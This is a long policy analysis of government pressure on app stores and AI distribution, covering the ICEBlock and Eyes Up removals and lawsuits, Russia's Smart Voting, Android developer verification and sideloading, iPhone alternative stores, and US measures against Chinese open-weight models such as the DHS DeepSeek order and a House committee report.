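Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The 'TikTok Ban' Will Soon Be Mirrored* (2026), an opinion piece published in July, predicts that the TikTok law will become a model for bans on Chinese AI. It cites reports that the Trump administration might ban advanced Chinese models, and calls the whole approach protectionism. Its account of the motives is one-sided, but Congress could write such a law, and bills introduced in 2025 suggest which questions the law would have to settle.

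A law about foreign-controlled chatbots would need a definition that doesn't depend on users seeing each other's posts. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 to keep minors away from AI companions, defines a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended requests and produces replies its developer did not fully determine in advance. That definition covers both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so a law about foreign control would also need a test of ownership.

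The law would also have to deal with apps that send questions to another company's model. The TikTok law depends on who operates the app, so an American developer could offer a Chinese model through an app with a different name. In January 2025, Hawley introduced a much broader bill that would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics warned that it could make it a crime for Americans to download a DeepSeek model. A ban on hosted services that send Americans' data to China would be narrower and easier to justify, but it wouldn't stop people from running the same models in the United States.

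A store can't be expected to investigate the shareholders and suppliers of every AI company. The government would have to name the apps, as China does by publishing a list of filed services, though an American list would presumably name forbidden apps instead of permitted ones. None of the main federal proposals of 2025 provided for a list of apps forbidden to the public. The App Store Accountability Act would require stores to check ages and get parents' consent, much as Utah's law does, and other bills would only stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI.

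The government would still have to defend the law in court. The TikTok ruling would help if the government's concern were that a foreign chatbot collects very personal conversations from millions of Americans. It would help much less if the concern were what the chatbot tells people, such as Chinese propaganda or dangerous medical advice. A court would then be more likely to treat the law as a restriction on speech and apply a stricter test.

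### Apple's removal of ICEBlock

Software developer Joshua Aaron released ICEBlock for the iPhone in April 2025. Users could report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers on a map, and people within five miles could see each report for four hours. According to Aaron's complaint, as described in MediaPost's *ICEBlock Developer Sues Trump Admin Over Censorship*, the app gained more than 1.1 million users within six months. Apple had approved it after about three weeks of discussion that, by Aaron's account, included the company's lawyers.

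Officials criticised the app from the summer, and a deadly shooting at an ICE office in Dallas in September increased the pressure. On 2 October, Bondi announced that the Justice Department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. It also removed similar apps.

Google had never carried ICEBlock, but it removed a similar app called Red Dot around the same time. Sethi (2025) writes in *No Kings, No Monopolies* that Google reportedly described ICE agents as a "vulnerable group". Bondi later took credit for the removals from both stores. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, accuses Google of "premature capitulation".

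There was a serious argument for removing ICEBlock, because an attacker could use its live map to find officers. But nobody, including Bondi, had said the app was illegal, and ordinary navigation apps let drivers report police speed traps. The safety argument is much weaker for Eyes Up, which Apple removed the same month. That app collects videos of ICE operations, and moderators check each one before it appears on a map. According to FIRE's *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al*, Apple had examined and approved Eyes Up a month earlier, then removed it under a rule against "mean-spirited" content. FIRE, a free-speech group, represents the app's creator in court.

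Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, points out that ICEBlock had no web version or Android app, so the removal would eventually end the service as people replaced their phones. TikTok, unlike ICEBlock, had a website to fall back on and a president working to bring its app back during the nearly four weeks it waited for a political solution.

### The lawsuits over the removals

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in Washington on 8 December 2025. Bloomberg Government reported in *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025) that Apple isn't a defendant. The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so Apple may generally refuse an app for its own reasons. Officials may criticise the app and try to persuade Apple to remove it, but they may not coerce the company. Aaron argues in his *Amended Complaint* (2026) that Bondi admitted to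 coercion when she announced the removal.

The government replied that Aaron had only assumed officials caused Apple's decision, since Apple had its own reasons to moderate its store. It also denied threatening anyone. Aaron answered that Bondi had publicly said Apple removed the app in response to her demand, and that warnings from officials had led him to abandon plans for an Android version. As of 16 November 2026, the court had not ruled on the government's request to dismiss the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

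A second case moved faster. In February 2026, FIRE sued in Chicago for Mark Hodges, who created Eyes Up, and Kae Rosado, whose Facebook group for reporting ICE sightings had nearly 100,000 members before Facebook disabled it. On 17 April, Judge Jorge Alonso found that they were likely to win. He pointed to the officials' demands and to their hints that the companies might face prosecution. Eric Goldman's blog's *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026) quotes his description of the statements as "thinly veiled threats". ("Jawboning" means pressing a company informally to do something the government has not ordered.)

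On 5 May the judge barred the officials from making formal or informal demands that Facebook suppress the group, and from threatening Facebook with sanctions for allowing the group back (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Order Granting Planitiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). In August he refused to dismiss the case. FIRE's *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app* (2026) reports that the government agreed on 12 November to a permanent injunction protecting both the group and Eyes Up.

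The injunction came 13 months after Apple removed Eyes Up. It stops the government from applying more pressure, but Goldman, a law professor, notes that the judge can't compel either company to restore anything. Apple can still keep the app out because it agrees with the officials or wants to avoid another dispute.

### Russia's pressure over Smart Voting

The method works even better for a government that can arrest a company's staff. Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny published an app called Smart Voting, which told people which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The authorities had already outlawed Navalny's organisation as extremist and treated the app as illegal interference in the election.

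Apple and Google removed the app on 17 September, the first of three days of voting. They had faced escalating pressure, including threats of arrest, according to The Star's *Critics warn of Apple, Google 'chokepoint' repression*. People who had already installed the app kept their copies, and supporters could still share the recommendations in other ways. But the removal came when undecided voters were most likely to look for the app. Even if a court had restored it within a week, that would have been too late for the vote.

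### Whether a useful chokepoint can be kept from misuse

Critics of app-store controls argue that any government that gains power over these controls can use them, even if they were built for good purposes. A team that Apple trains to find chatbots that harm children could also look for an AI tool that helps people organise protests. The ACLU warns that wherever such a control exists, "the would-be censors will try to use it."

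The history gives this argument a good deal of support, and the pressure has come from more than one side of politics. Tsai recalls that in 2011 a group of Democratic senators asked Apple to remove apps showing where police were checking for drunk drivers. Apple first defended the apps as good for public safety, then banned them after senators questioned the company at a hearing. In 2019 Apple removed a map that protesters in Hong Kong used to follow the police. Sethi adds that Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The companies made that decision themselves, but it showed how much depends on two firms.

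However, the ICEBlock case also weakens the argument against new app store laws, because Bondi didn't need one to get the app removed. The stores already have power over apps, and refusing to regulate AI apps would leave that power available for private demands. A narrow law that lets officials order the removal of nudify apps adds little to the danger if they can't easily stretch it to cover other apps, while a law against anything that "threatens public order" would add much more. The risk also grows if stores must build systems to monitor what people say to chatbots, since a later government could order them to monitor other things.

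A duty to publish every government request and send it to the developer, with a short delay where publicity would endanger someone, would make abuse easier to challenge. The lawsuits over the ICE apps had unusually good evidence because Bondi boasted about what she had done. If she had kept quiet, as Apple did about its warnings to xAI, the developers might never have been able to link the removals to the government. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint about pressure on social networks in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs couldn't show such a link. In November 2025, digital rights groups had to sue two federal departments to learn what officials had said to the companies, Sethi reports.

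Court review has to come early to be useful. TikTok could challenge its law before the deadline because Congress had debated and published the law, and the company got a final ruling two days before the ban began. ICEBlock disappeared the same day officials demanded its removal. A law could require the government to get a court's approval before a removal, or within a few days in an emergency. This rule would probably have stopped the demand to remove ICEBlock, since officials could not name a law that the app broke. It would offer little protection in a country whose judges follow the government, as the Smart Voting case shows.

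Officials' own promises of restraint are much less reliable. On his first day in office, Trump signed an order condemning federal pressure on companies to suppress speech. Calvert (2026) observes in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* that Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, then applied the kind of pressure the order had condemned.

Apple publishes a yearly count of the apps it removes after government demands, which helps outsiders see patterns. The great majority of the removals in its 2022 report were in China. But a yearly count comes too late to help a particular developer, and it may omit the most important cases. Apple removed the ICE apps under its own rules on objectionable content, so it could classify the removals as ordinary enforcement and leave them out of the count. A more useful report would list every removal that followed contact with an official,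 whichever rule the store cited.

The ACLU and Sethi have more confidence in other ways of distributing apps. If iPhone owners could install apps from rival stores, a government could no longer make an app unavailable through a demand to Apple alone. Both point to the European Union, where the Digital Markets Act has forced Apple to allow such stores. The ACLU warns that apps in those stores still need Apple's notarisation, and that Google's developer verification could give governments similar control over Android apps, so rival stores aren't fully independent of either company.

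More channels would also make justified removals less effective. A store that carries ICEBlock might be run by people who value free speech, but another could make its money from nudify apps. The web already gives chatbots much of the protection that more channels would offer. Small apps that exist only on phones, as ICEBlock did, would gain the most from another channel.

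## Limits on installing apps from outside the store

After an app leaves the official store, people can sometimes still install it from elsewhere. This has long been much easier on Android than on an iPhone, but the two systems are becoming more alike. Competition laws have made Apple allow other app stores in some places, and Google has begun to require Android developers to identify themselves even if they never use Google Play.

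### How developer verification works

Google's requirement covers "certified" Android devices, which ship with Google's services. These make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

A developer first has to prove who they are. Individuals supply government identification, and organisations need a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain. A full account costs $25, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. The developer then registers each app under its package name, a unique label such as com.example.chat, and shows that they hold its signing key, the secret file used to sign every version.

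Google does not inspect the app as part of this process. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) compares the process to an airport's identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Google Play has required developers to identify themselves since 2023, so the change mainly affects people who distribute apps elsewhere.

When someone installs an app, a Google service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it. If so, installation goes ahead as usual. If not, the phone refuses the app unless its owner has turned on what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, describes how to do this:

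1. Turn on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. Confirm that nobody is coaching you to turn off the protection.
3. Restart the phone and unlock it again, which cuts off any call or remote connection a scammer may be using.
4. Wait one day, then confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. Allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The owner does this only once, though each unregistered app still brings up a warning. Programmers can avoid the wait by installing apps from a computer with a tool called Android Debug Bridge (ADB). Employers can also put unregistered apps on devices they manage. Students and hobbyists can share an app without paying or showing identification, but only on a limited number of devices. Google has raised that limit from 20 to 50, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

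The check also applies to updates, so if the owner turns the advanced flow off, unregistered apps can no longer update. Google's rules don't stop an app already on the phone from opening.

### What applied in December 2026

Google originally said that the first stage would start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where every app installed on a certified device would have to come from a verified developer. It later narrowed this stage.

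| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Verification opens to all developers |
| August 2026 | Google launches the advanced flow and the free accounts for students and hobbyists |
| 30 September 2026 | The check begins in the four countries for apps from seven stores |
| January 2027 (planned) | The check starts to extend to every country, beginning with the same seven distributors |
| Over the following months (planned) | The check extends to every source, including direct downloads |

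The seven stores are Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. According to Google's FAQ, the requirement does not yet apply to apps people sideload directly or get from other stores. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) is less clear, and gives the impression that sideloaded apps already needed the advanced flow when the check began.

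In December 2026, a person in Jakarta could still download an unregistered chatbot app from its maker's website and install it. The phone would block the app only if it came from one of the seven stores. Google had not yet begun enforcing the check outside the first four countries.

Few people will notice the change even in 2027. Pogorelec reports that registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs worldwide. The remaining installs matter disproportionately because they include apps whose developers can't or won't identify themselves.

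### iPhones in the EU and Japan

An iPhone owner with a computer can load an app onto their own phone using a free developer account, but the app stops working after seven days unless they renew it. That is too much trouble for most people.

To comply with the Digital Markets Act, Apple opened iPhones in the EU to alternative stores in March 2024, and soon afterwards let some established developers offer apps from their own websites. Alternative stores include AltStore PAL and one run by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act took full effect on 18 December 2025. Apple now allows alternative stores there too, but did not extend website downloads to Japan.

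Apple still checks every app in these stores through notarisation. The developer, who needs an Apple developer account, uploads the app to Apple. Automated scans and human reviewers look for malware and signs of fraud, and check that the app does roughly what its developer claims. Apple then signs the app, and an iPhone won't install it without that signature. Notarisation gives Apple more control than developer verification gives Google, because Apple checks the app as well as the developer's identity.

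Apple applies fewer rules to apps distributed outside its own store, and it doesn't reject them merely for being pornographic. In February 2025 AltStore PAL began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography, which Apple had notarised. Apple responded that it did not approve of the app and would never carry it in the App Store. An AI companion that Apple removes for sexual content might therefore return through an alternative store, though an app that makes fake nude images of real people could still break other rules or the criminal law.

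Apple has sometimes refused or withdrawn notarisation:

- In June 2024 it refused UTM SE, a program that runs old computer operating systems on an iPhone, both for the App Store and for alternative stores. It accepted the program the next month.
- In July 2024 it twice rejected Epic's store because an install button and a label looked too much like its own. It approved the store after Epic complained publicly.
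- In July 2025 it withdrew the right of iTorrent's developer to distribute apps outside the App Store. People had been getting iTorrent, a file-sharing app, from AltStore PAL. Apple later told the news site TorrentFreak that it had acted to comply with government sanctions rules.

None of these was an AI app, but the iTorrent case is the closest to what a government might want, because Apple ended an app's distribution through a store it did not run and cited government rules as the reason. The Hot Tub case shows that an alternative store can carry apps Apple dislikes, as long as Apple is willing to sign them.

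### More stores, but one register of developers

Competition law is also opening Android further. Epic sued Google in 2020 over its control of app distribution, and the companies reached a new settlement in March 2026. Google's *A new era for choice and openness* announces a programme called Registered App Stores, which Google planned to launch by the end of 2026. The programme will make rival stores easier to install if they meet certain quality and safety standards. Stores that don't join will keep the existing installation process, according to Android Authority.

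Under the settlement, Google also agreed to prohibit phone makers from making the single-screen installation of a registered store more burdensome. Some phone makers had added their own warning screens to sideloading, according to Android Authority. In the United States, Google told developers that from 22 July 2026 it would start supplying their Google Play listings to rival stores unless they opted out.

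Android users may soon be able to install rival stores more easily. But once Google's developer check covers every source, each app in those stores will need a developer whom Google has verified, unless the user has turned on the advanced flow. Security policy therefore gives Google a register of nearly everyone who supplies apps to these stores, even as competition policy increases the number of stores.

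The two policies can coexist in law. The DMA lets a company such as Google take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect a device's security, and Japan's law also has exceptions for security and for protecting young people. The European Pirate Party (2026), a federation of digital rights parties, has asked the European Commission to investigate whether verification breaches the DMA. A central issue would be whether a less intrusive measure could protect users equally well.

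Several independent bodies could verify developers instead, much as many organisations issue the certificates that identify secure websites. Developers would still be accountable, but a rival store would not depend on Google's register. Malicious developers might look for the least careful verifier, so phones would need a way to stop accepting approvals from a careless one.

### Google's evidence on malware

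Google said in August 2025 that it had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded internet sources than from Google Play. By March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Google didn't explain in either announcement how it calculated the ratio, or whether it counted apps, installations or infected phones. The increase therefore doesn't show that sideloading became more dangerous in those months.

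A ratio is also a poor measure of how common malware is. If one in 100,000 installs from Google Play were malicious, 90 times that rate would still be less than one in a thousand. Google's *Android Security 2017 Report* has an older measure that is easier to interpret. It found that devices using only Google Play were nine times less likely to get a potentially harmful app than devices that also used other sources. Part of that gap may be due to who sideloads, since someone looking for pirated games takes risks that an F-Droid user doesn't.

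The claim that sideloading is riskier is entirely believable. The figures are much weaker evidence that identifying developers will help, because they don't show how many malicious apps came from repeat offenders. Frey says identification has helped Google Play since 2023, but gives no numbers. Google Play still carried some of the apps in the hidden nudify network that WIRED exposed in 2026, so identification had not kept them out.

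Google has a better argument for the one-day wait. Forsythe describes scammers who stay on the phone with a frightened victim and talk them through each security warning. A restart ends the call, and a day's delay gives the victim time to ask someone for advice. He cites a survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the previous year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion, but those figures cover all scams, not only those involving malicious apps.

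Google could provide better evidence by comparing fraud in the first four countries before and after the check began. That comparison would have been of little use in 2026, because the first stage left out the direct downloads that scammers would probably use.

### The objections, and how well Google answers them

F-Droid distributes open-source apps written by other people, and it says it can't force those developers to register with Google. It also doesn't want to register the apps itself, because that would amount to taking over the exclusive right to distribute them. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports F-Droid's warning that the registration requirement would create a "choke point" and could effectively shut the store down.

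Google has since published a guide to registering apps on open-source stores, and it now lets developers register several signing keys for one app. A willing developer could presumably approve a version signed by F-Droid as well as their own. This would not help an app whose developer has disappeared or insists on remaining anonymous. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reports that F-Droid announced the biggest update to its own app in a decade in September 2026. That is a good sign for the store, but the check had not yet reached it.

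Digital rights groups worry more about what governments could do with the system. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, shares the ACLU's concern that officials will misuse such controls, and warns that having a database of developers will encourage officials to ask for names. Its example is someone who makes a VPN for dissidents in a country where distributing one could lead to prosecution. In an open letter of February 2026, reproduced by the software company Nextcloud (2026), more than 30 organisations, including F-Droid and the Tor Project, also say that central registration would let Google disable any app across Android for any reason.

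Google replies that developers who want to stay anonymous can use a limited account or rely on the advanced flow. The limited account covers only 50 devices, too few for a VPN that thousands of people need. The advanced flow would work, but every user would have to complete it, including people who are nervous about changing security settings. GreatFire's *Hidden Gatekeeping* calls Android's openness one of the last safeguards against censorship, but it would protect fewer people if they had to wait a day to install an app this way.

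The campaign Keep Android Open counts nine steps in the advanced flow and calls it a deterrent. The campaign overstates when it says Google will block unregistered apps with "no opt-out", since the advanced flow is an opt-out and has been available since August 2026. Its better point is that the flow runs through Google Play services, which Google can update without changing the operating system, so people who depend on the flow have only Google's word that it will stay.

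### A government and a delisted chatbot

Suppose a government has persuaded Apple and Google to delist a foreign chatbot and now wants to stop people from installing it from anywhere else. The provider offers the Android app on its own website and is willing to put the iPhone version in an alternative store.

| Phone and rules | What the government could demand | Who could still install the app |
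|---|---|---|
| Android before verification | That internet providers block the download page, or that Google's malware scanner flag the app | Anyone who finds a copy and accepts the warnings |
| Android once the check covers every source | That Google cancel the app's registration in that country | People who have set up the advanced flow or use ADB |
| iPhone with only Apple's store | Nothing more is needed to stop ordinary downloads | Almost nobody |
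| iPhone with alternative stores | That Apple withdraw notarisation, or that each store drop the app | Almost nobody if Apple withdraws notarisation |

Under Android's old rules, the government had no single company to approach. Google could use its malware scanner, Play Protect, against an app, but a chatbot that breaks a privacy law isn't malware, and users can turn the scanner off. Blocking one download page leaves copies elsewhere. Most of the apps India banned in 2020 still worked for anyone with a copy, and TikTok offered its Android app from its own website while American stores refused to carry it.

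Under the new rules, a government could ask a single company, Google, to block an app. If Google cancelled the app's registration, phones would not install it from any website or rival store unless the owner had turned on the advanced flow. Someone else could repackage the app under a different name, but would have to identify themselves to Google first. No government is known to have made such a demand, and Google's FAQ does not explain how the company would respond to one.

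Some of the governments most likely to ask Google to block an AI service have welcomed verification. Indonesia's communications ministry praised the plan in 2025 as a "balanced approach", a few months before Indonesia blocked Grok. Indonesia has a serious problem with scam apps, so its support isn't evidence of a hidden motive. But officials who already order internet providers to block an AI service could easily think of asking Google to block it too.

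Google does not run the check on phones in countries under comprehensive sanctions, because it can't legally do business with developers there. People in those countries can still install unregistered apps, so the check would not help their governments.

Cancelling a registration would mostly affect casual users, since a determined user could install the app after waiting a day. Existing users would keep the app but get no updates, as happens after a delisting. Apple's signature is a tighter control on iPhones in the EU and Japan, because they have no equivalent of the advanced flow.

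None of these measures restricts browsers. A person who can't install the chatbot can open its website on the same phone and can usually add an icon for it to the home screen. The measures don't affect Windows or Linux computers either.

Controls on installation therefore add little to a delisting for an ordinary chatbot. They would matter more for an AI assistant that reads the screen or operates other apps, which a website normally can't do on a phone.

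## Chinese open-weight models in the United States

App delistings and national blocks rely on companies that stay involved while people use a service. The app store supplies updates, the internet provider carries the traffic, and the AI company runs the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs none of the three. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their models, and American companies have built products on them. In 2026 the US government ordered DeepSeek out of its civilian agencies, and two congressional committees investigated how American businesses use Chinese models.

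### Copies that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, and free software can run it offline. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one Chinese military project called for running models from four Chinese developers on an isolated network.

The owner of a copy can also change it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the owner's examples, such as past conversations with customers, and shifts some of its numbers. Quantisation rounds the numbers so they take up less memory. Either process produces new files, which the owner can rename, publish or build into a product. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the original avoided. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows such changes, even for commercial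 use.

Removing a model's original files from a website does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. Users who had kept the files put up a mirror on the same site. A court could order the site to take down both pages, but the copies on private computers, many of them abroad, would remain.

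Developers can't recall downloaded copies either. Prokerala points out that a business can keep using a model it has downloaded after the developer changes the terms for newer versions. So a Chinese company couldn't switch off a model that an American business already runs on its own servers, though it could withhold the next one.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether someone can run a model at home depends mostly on memory. The parameters have to fit in the computer's memory, and the space they need is roughly:

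memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 or 8 bits each, and quantisation can reduce this to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB), where dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at 4 bits.

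The table applies the formula to three Chinese models from 2025, using the sizes in their developers' documentation.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 16.4 GB | 8.2 GB | 4.1 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

A good phone has 12 or 16 GB of memory, so the smallest of these models fits if its weights are stored at 4 bits each. Some memory must remain free for the operating system and the conversation, which takes up more as it grows.

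Kimi K2 needs a server because all of its trillion parameters must be available in memory. According to Moonshot's documentation, the model uses only 32 billion of them for each fragment of text, which reduces the computation, but the selection changes each time. A typical server for this work has eight processors with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. Not every large model needs a server, since Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 GB, enough for DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits per parameter, but few people own one.

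Model size matters for control because most people and companies that want to use the largest models must rent computers from someone else. Small models are much less capable, but anyone with a recent phone or laptop can keep one indefinitely.

### The Homeland Security order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their computer systems. Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 is dated 24 July 2026, and the department published it on 20 October. It covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not cover national security systems, but in December 2025 Congress had already passed a law against using DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies'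 national security systems.

The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an interagency council examine a supplier and recommend excluding it. The secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence may then issue an order to the agencies they are responsible for. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the first public order, which the intelligence director's office issued in September 2025 against the software company Acronis. The order barred contractors with new contracts from supplying Acronis products to the agencies it covered.

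The DeepSeek order doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), so Americans are still free to download DeepSeek's models. The government is acting as a customer, so it needs no power over app stores or internet providers.

The clause on third-party products extends the order to downloaded weights. It plainly covers a customer-service tool that runs a fine-tuned copy of R1 on an American server. Its coverage is less clear for the small models that DeepSeek also released in January 2025, which it made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. An agency that used the Llama version would be running an American model altered with Chinese data. It is also unclear whether the result would count as a DeepSeek "implementation" if an American company did the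 same training itself.

Agencies also have to find third-party products that contain DeepSeek's models. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls these versions a "major tracking challenge". An agency can look for traffic to DeepSeek's servers, but a local copy sends none, so officials mostly depend on suppliers to tell them what a product contains.

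Most of the risks the department listed concern DeepSeek's hosted service. The department warned that the service collects personal information and may track users, that prompts may go to China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain them, and that the iPhone app has serious security flaws. None of these risks applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own computers. The only listed risk that clearly does is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The department could defend the broader ban as simpler to enforce, because officials don't have to work out where a DeepSeek model runs.

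Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, for example because removal would disrupt essential work. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. Agencies may have received the order sooner, but a contractor that first heard of it in October would have been too late to ask its agency to request an exception.

A separate rule for government contracts took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that contractors must pass most of its requirements on to subcontractors that develop or run a language model handling government data. They don't have to pass on the requirements about origin and foreign control for "fully open" models, whose training data and code are public, or for components that qualify as open-source software. Most Chinese developers publish the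 weights but not the training data, so their models wouldn't be fully open, though some might qualify as open-source components. The rule doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems.

### What the House committees found

In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating Airbnb, the home-rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They added the delivery company DoorDash in July. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November as *Beijing's AI Playbook*.

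All three companies used Chinese models, in different ways:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
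- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found that roughly the first 20 pages of the 50-page House report contain no accusation that any of the companies had broken a law. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

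The lack of payments is one reason the committees found the use of Chinese models hard to track. A government can normally follow a foreign product through customs records, invoices or contracts, but a free download leaves none of these. The committees' one broad measure was that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. This shows that the models are popular, but it is a poor measure of how many Americans depend on them, because it counts downloads rather than users. Automated systems may download the same files many times, and a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

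The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions.

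DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That is much faster than replacing radios on cell towers across the country. A carrier can see which towers have Huawei equipment, but a company may not know that software it has bought contains a Chinese model, so finding the models could be harder than replacing them.

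### Proposals for sanctions and disclosure

The committees made 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also want the government to support American open-weight models and test Chinese ones systematically. None of the recommendations that Bot Mutiny lists would ban ordinary companies from using Chinese models.

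One group of recommendations concerns penalties for "illicit extraction". In September three US security agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had trained their models on large numbers of answers taken from American ones, and that the Chinese government probably knew. This practice, called distillation, breaks the American companies' terms of use when a competitor does it without permission. The penalties could be trade restrictions. In 2025 a government committee had already approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, but Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the administration held off publishing the decision to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

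The Entity List would be a weak way to stop Americans from using a model. It restricts American exports, such as advanced chips, to listed firms, but doesn't forbid anyone to download the models those firms give away. The Chinese developer Zhipu was already on the list in 2026 when it released a model that US government testers called the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. A listing may slow a developer's future work by making computing power harder to obtain, but it has no effect on models already published.

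The disclosure proposal is more promising. The committees want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models in a product and where they came from, and a common standard for recording a model's origin. A hospital buying a scheduling assistant, for example, could see that the product runs a fine-tuned version of Qwen on an American server, and decide whether that is acceptable. China's labelling rule for AI apps already gives users some of this information.

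Disclosure would have helped Cursor's customers, who had no easy way to learn that Composer 2 was built from a Moonshot model. It would work less well against a supplier willing to lie, because repeated fine-tuning and merging can obscure where a model came from. Lawmakers would also need to decide how closely a model must derive from a Chinese one before disclosure is required. Buyers would learn very little from a label that applied equally to a copy of DeepSeek's R1 and to a model trained on a few thousand of DeepSeek's answers.

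### Who could still act as a gatekeeper

Model-hosting sites are the closest equivalent to app stores for open-weight models. They publish rules, help people find models and can remove a model's page. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for racism. Copies remained available elsewhere.

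*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, examines this and similar incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models. Gorwa and Veale consider models unusually difficult to moderate because a model can contain unlawful content and also be a tool with many uses. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model to learn what it does, and may still miss the harmful part. The sites have responded with licences, limits on who may download a model, and automated checks. Gorwa and Veale regard these methods as important but limited.

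Models removed from one site can reappear on another. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Sites can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint.

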